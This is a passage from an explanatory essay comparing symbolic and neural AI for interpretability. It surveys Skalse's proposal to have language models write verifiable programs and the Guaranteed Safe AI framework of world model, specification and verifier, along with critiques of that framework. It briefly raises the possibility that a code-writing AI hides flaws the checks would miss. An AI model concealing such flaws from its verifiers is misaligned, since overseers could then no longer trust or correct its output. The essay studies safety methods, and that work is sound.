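An engineer can still prove that nobody gets t3 without r2, because the proof doesn't depend on what either symbol means. To find out what r2 means, the engineer has to look at the people who have it. If they all have a local address, r2 might mean "resident", but it might also cover people who only own a holiday home in the area. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to pictures of trees have the same problem, since the neuron might respond to anything green and leafy.

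Putting the labels back shows what the author of the rules meant by each symbol, but the symbols may no longer match those meanings. Suppose the office counts anyone with a university card as a student, and the university starts giving cards to former students. The low-income rule is as easy to read as before, but it now applies to the wrong people. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because with an unlabelled network it is at least obvious that nobody understands it.

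The argument is weaker for systems that people write by hand, because someone decided how "student" gets its value, and an official can look up the form and its definition. Wentworth responds by comparing systems that do the same job. Nobody can write by hand rules that do everything a large neural network does, so a symbolic system that matched one would have to learn most of its symbols from data, without anyone having defined them.

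The premise about what interpretation means is also too narrow. People want to know how the parts of a system combine as well as what they refer to, and the proof about r2 and t3 shows that explicit rules help people understand how the parts combine even when the labels are gone. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing standard probability calculations on a huge diagram of causes and effects, that would be a major advance even if they could not tell what most of the diagram referred to. Someone who builds such a diagram directly knows from the start that the system calculates this way.

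For some tasks, the symbolic version is also much simpler. A programmer can add hours on a clock with one line of code that adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 12. Small neural networks trained on sums of this kind have learned to get the same answers by turning the numbers into waves and combining them, a method that is much harder to follow.

### Five parameters or a trillion

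Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, commented that five unlabelled parameters (learned values that nobody has named) are easier to understand than five thousand. Byrnes thinks a symbolic model may well need far fewer parameters than a neural network for the same task. But if the symbolic model has a trillion and the network has a quadrillion, people can't understand either one.

The symbolic model is a thousand times smaller in both cases. At one second per parameter, a person could get through five parameters in five seconds and 5,000 in less than an hour and a half, but a trillion would take about 31,700 years. Making a model a thousand times smaller therefore helps people only if the smaller model is small enough to study.

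It is also uncertain whether symbolic models would be much smaller than neural networks. Another comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* predicts that flexible probability models will need roughly as many parameters as neural networks, with two exceptions. The first is when people understand a process well enough to fix most of the model in advance, as they may in a physics experiment. The second is when the data are so noisy that a larger model could not extract any more information. CORELS's three rules for predicting new criminal charges seem to fit the second exception, since even the best methods were wrong about a third of the time. Neither exception applies to ordinary language, which nobody can describe with a short theory and which contains a vast amount of usable information.

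A general system would have to know what colour tyres usually are, what people wear to a funeral and which inequality is worth trying in a proof. The program that learns all this could be short and clear, as the code that trains a neural network is. That program would show how the system acquires its knowledge, but people would still have to understand the knowledge itself. Expert systems had a similar division between a compact inference engine and a much larger rule base.

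### Large models that people do understand

Some symbolic systems are large, useful and still fairly well understood. The Unity game engine contains a configurable model of the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates the global spread of disease. Probably no single person understands every part of any one of them, but teams can explain, test and repair them. These examples show that a model can be simple enough to understand and still be useful.

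Large simulation programs are manageable because their designers started from theories of optics, mechanics or epidemiology and gave each part a definite job. If shadows look wrong in RenderMan, a programmer knows roughly where to look. A rule base learned from data would have no such plan unless the learning method imposed one.

The examples are weaker evidence about general AI because each covers a subject that people already understood well enough to write down. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a mathematician senses that an approach is promising. A system that learned a billion such hunches could store each one as an explicit rule, but people would still have to work out what the rules meant.

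### Do easier alternatives to neural networks exist?

A 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that a much more readable route to general AI probably does not exist. The title refers to the huge tables of numbers that make up a neural network. The argument has three parts:

- All known examples of general intelligence use a very large number of simple, connected units. Animal brains do, and neural networks overtook hand-built systems for vision, speech and translation within a few years.
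- Among systems of this type, matrices are the easiest to study. Researchers can copy a network, stop it and read every number in it, whereas even measuring the strength of one connection in a brain is hard.
- Most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent what people write about, which is almost everything.

The evidence from brains is weaker than it looks, because evolution can only make small changes to what already exists. For example, it never gave animals wheels, even though wheels work well on roads. The history of software is better evidence, though some hand-built systems succeeded. Programmers wrote rules for judging chess positions that worked well for decades before neural networks did better.

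The point about subject matter is the most convincing. The subject matter sets a minimum complexity for any system with the same knowledge, whatever form that knowledge takes. But neural networks may be much more complex than this minimum. For example, a single neuron often helps to represent several unrelated concepts, which makes the network harder to read. This difficulty comes from the way the network stores information rather than from the subject matter.

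One objection is that 1a3orn's conclusion conflicts with the hope of understanding neural networks. If researchers ever fully explain how a network works, they will have a higher-level description of it, which a programmer could turn into an explicit program. A readable alternative would then exist, so it makes sense to look for one now.

A program can exist and still be impossible to find directly. Many neural networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum and pass it on only if it is positive. Each unit therefore acts as a yes-or-no test, so an engineer could in principle rewrite the network as a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers. With 300 units, the tree could have $2^{300}$ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program might learn the network in minutes, but it would never finish learning such a tree branch by branch.

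This example also shows that an explicit equivalent need not be readable. Supporters of the objection have in mind the method that the network actually uses, rather than a giant tree. MIPS recovered such methods from very small networks, but only after training had found them. *How transparency changed over time* distinguishes two possible reasons why the most accurate models are hard to interpret. Either no equally accurate readable model exists, or one exists and nobody knows how to find it. The second possibility is more hopeful, but engineers still couldn't build such a model today.

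Researchers can also push a network towards a simpler structure during training. One method is sparsity, which means leaving most of the possible connections unused. *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* claims that training becomes 100 to 1,000 times less efficient when the network is sparse enough to help people understand it. At that rate, a training run that now costs 100 million dollars would cost between 10 and 100 billion. Weaker sparsity reduces efficiency less but leaves the network almost as confusing as before.

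*A new approach to interpretability* (2026) describes Sutra, a programming language whose programs compile into a form that can be trained like a neural network. After training, the new parameters can be written back into the source code, which then reproduces the trained network's behaviour to within rounding error. So far this works only for particular parameters in small demonstrations. This method guarantees that the code and the network agree, which labels alone cannot do, but a program with a billion learned numbers would still be unreadable. The essay also reports that Wentworth's argument remains the standard objection to such projects, and quotes a view that no combination of networks and symbols has yet shown a meaningfully better safety property than ordinary deep learning.

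### Letting a neural network write the program

Joar Skalse's 2023 essay *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* proposes using neural networks to write readable programs. With a proof checker, you don't need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but most outputs are harder to check. To trust a chess move, for instance, you need to be good at chess or trust the player. Skalse suggests having the network write a program that chooses the moves. If people can understand and verify the program, they can trust its moves without trusting the network.

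Skalse's main example is medical advice. A language model trained not to recommend homeopathy probably won't, but nobody can test every possible question. If the model instead writes an expert system, an engineer may be able to prove that no input will make the system recommend it. This is the same kind of check as proving that only residents get the supplement.

The essay drew three main objections:

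- A network able to write a program for general AI would itself have to be a general AI, so someone would already have built the dangerous system. Skalse replies that the purpose is to get a system people can trust, and that they need not trust its author if they can verify the result. The author must still not hide anything that the checks would miss.
- Intelligence may depend on so many untidy habits and exceptions that no readable program can reproduce it. Skalse grants that this is possible, but points out that attempts to fully understand neural networks would then fail too.
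- On a task such as judging whether a review is positive, a pile of special rules may break more often than a trained network. Readable rules would help people understand the failures but would not prevent them. Skalse accepts some loss of performance, as long as it is not too large.

Skalse thinks the main weakness of expert systems is the labour needed to build them. IBM's Watson took a large team four years, whereas a large group of language models might do centuries' worth of programming in a weekend. This part of the argument has become much stronger since 2023, because AI can now write millions of lines of formal proof in days.

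Checking the program is harder. A kernel can check a proof of any length against a one-line theorem, but nobody can define good medical advice in one line. An engineer can forbid the program to recommend homeopathy or doses above a fixed limit, and a solver will catch even a hidden rule that breaks the limit only for patients with twelve particular features. But it won't catch a rule that gives poor advice in a way nobody thought to forbid. People would have to read the program to find such a rule, and its size again makes that hard.

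Skalse's proposal could still be useful if it only partly succeeds. For example, a chess program can search through possible moves with ordinary code and use a neural network only to judge the resulting positions. People then understand more of the system than if one network chose every move, although the network's judgement, which often decides the game, is still opaque.

### Guaranteed safe AI

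Another approach leaves the AI itself opaque and makes its surroundings explicit instead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components. A world model describes what the AI's actions would do, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the actions meet the specification according to the world model. The components can be more or less rigorous:

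| Component | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A black-box simulator trained on data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI | Formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

Suppose an AI controls the heater of an incubator that must never exceed 40 degrees. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees. If the incubator is at 35 degrees and the AI requests one minute of heating, the verifier approves the request because the temperature can reach at most 38. If the AI requests two minutes, the verifier rejects the request because the temperature could reach 41. The verifier's decision does not depend on how the AI chose its request. But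 if the heater sometimes adds 6 degrees in a minute, the world model is wrong, and the verifier will approve a request that can overheat the incubator.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

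$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety over 1,000 steps. With one in a million, it guarantees 99.9 per cent. Long plans therefore need a very accurate model and a justified estimate of $\varepsilon$.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, because it would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but the verifier may reject almost every useful action if the range is wide.

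### Criticism of the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort studying specific threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also predicts that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that developers will therefore keep using systems that nobody can verify.

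Andrew Dickson makes a similar criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor. A comment on Dickson's essay adds that proving that a program does its job is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else. A program might send a series of harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the world model would have to include every system the program could reach and all the bugs in those systems.

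Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Cedar's designers did this for access rules. Omohundro aims to protect computers and other infrastructure from attack by AI, which is easier than proving that a general AI will always behave well.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by another co-author, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as what it states is true. The incubator model works this way, since it gives only a range for the temperature. Similarly, scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. Rejecting every virus that fails this check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. A monitor could also compare the model's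 predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup system if they differ.

The reply recommends guaranteed safe AI for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well, but not for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. This limit is a reasonable answer to the critics, but it excludes the tasks for which people most want a general AI. The reply also calls for world models that people can audit, so the models would have to stay readable as they grew.

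The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind, with Dalrymple as a technical adviser. ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* starts from the fact that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. Its priorities include secure software and hardware. Such systems are promising places to start because people designed them and can describe them more exactly than a patient or a conversation. A model of them can still leave out something important. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.
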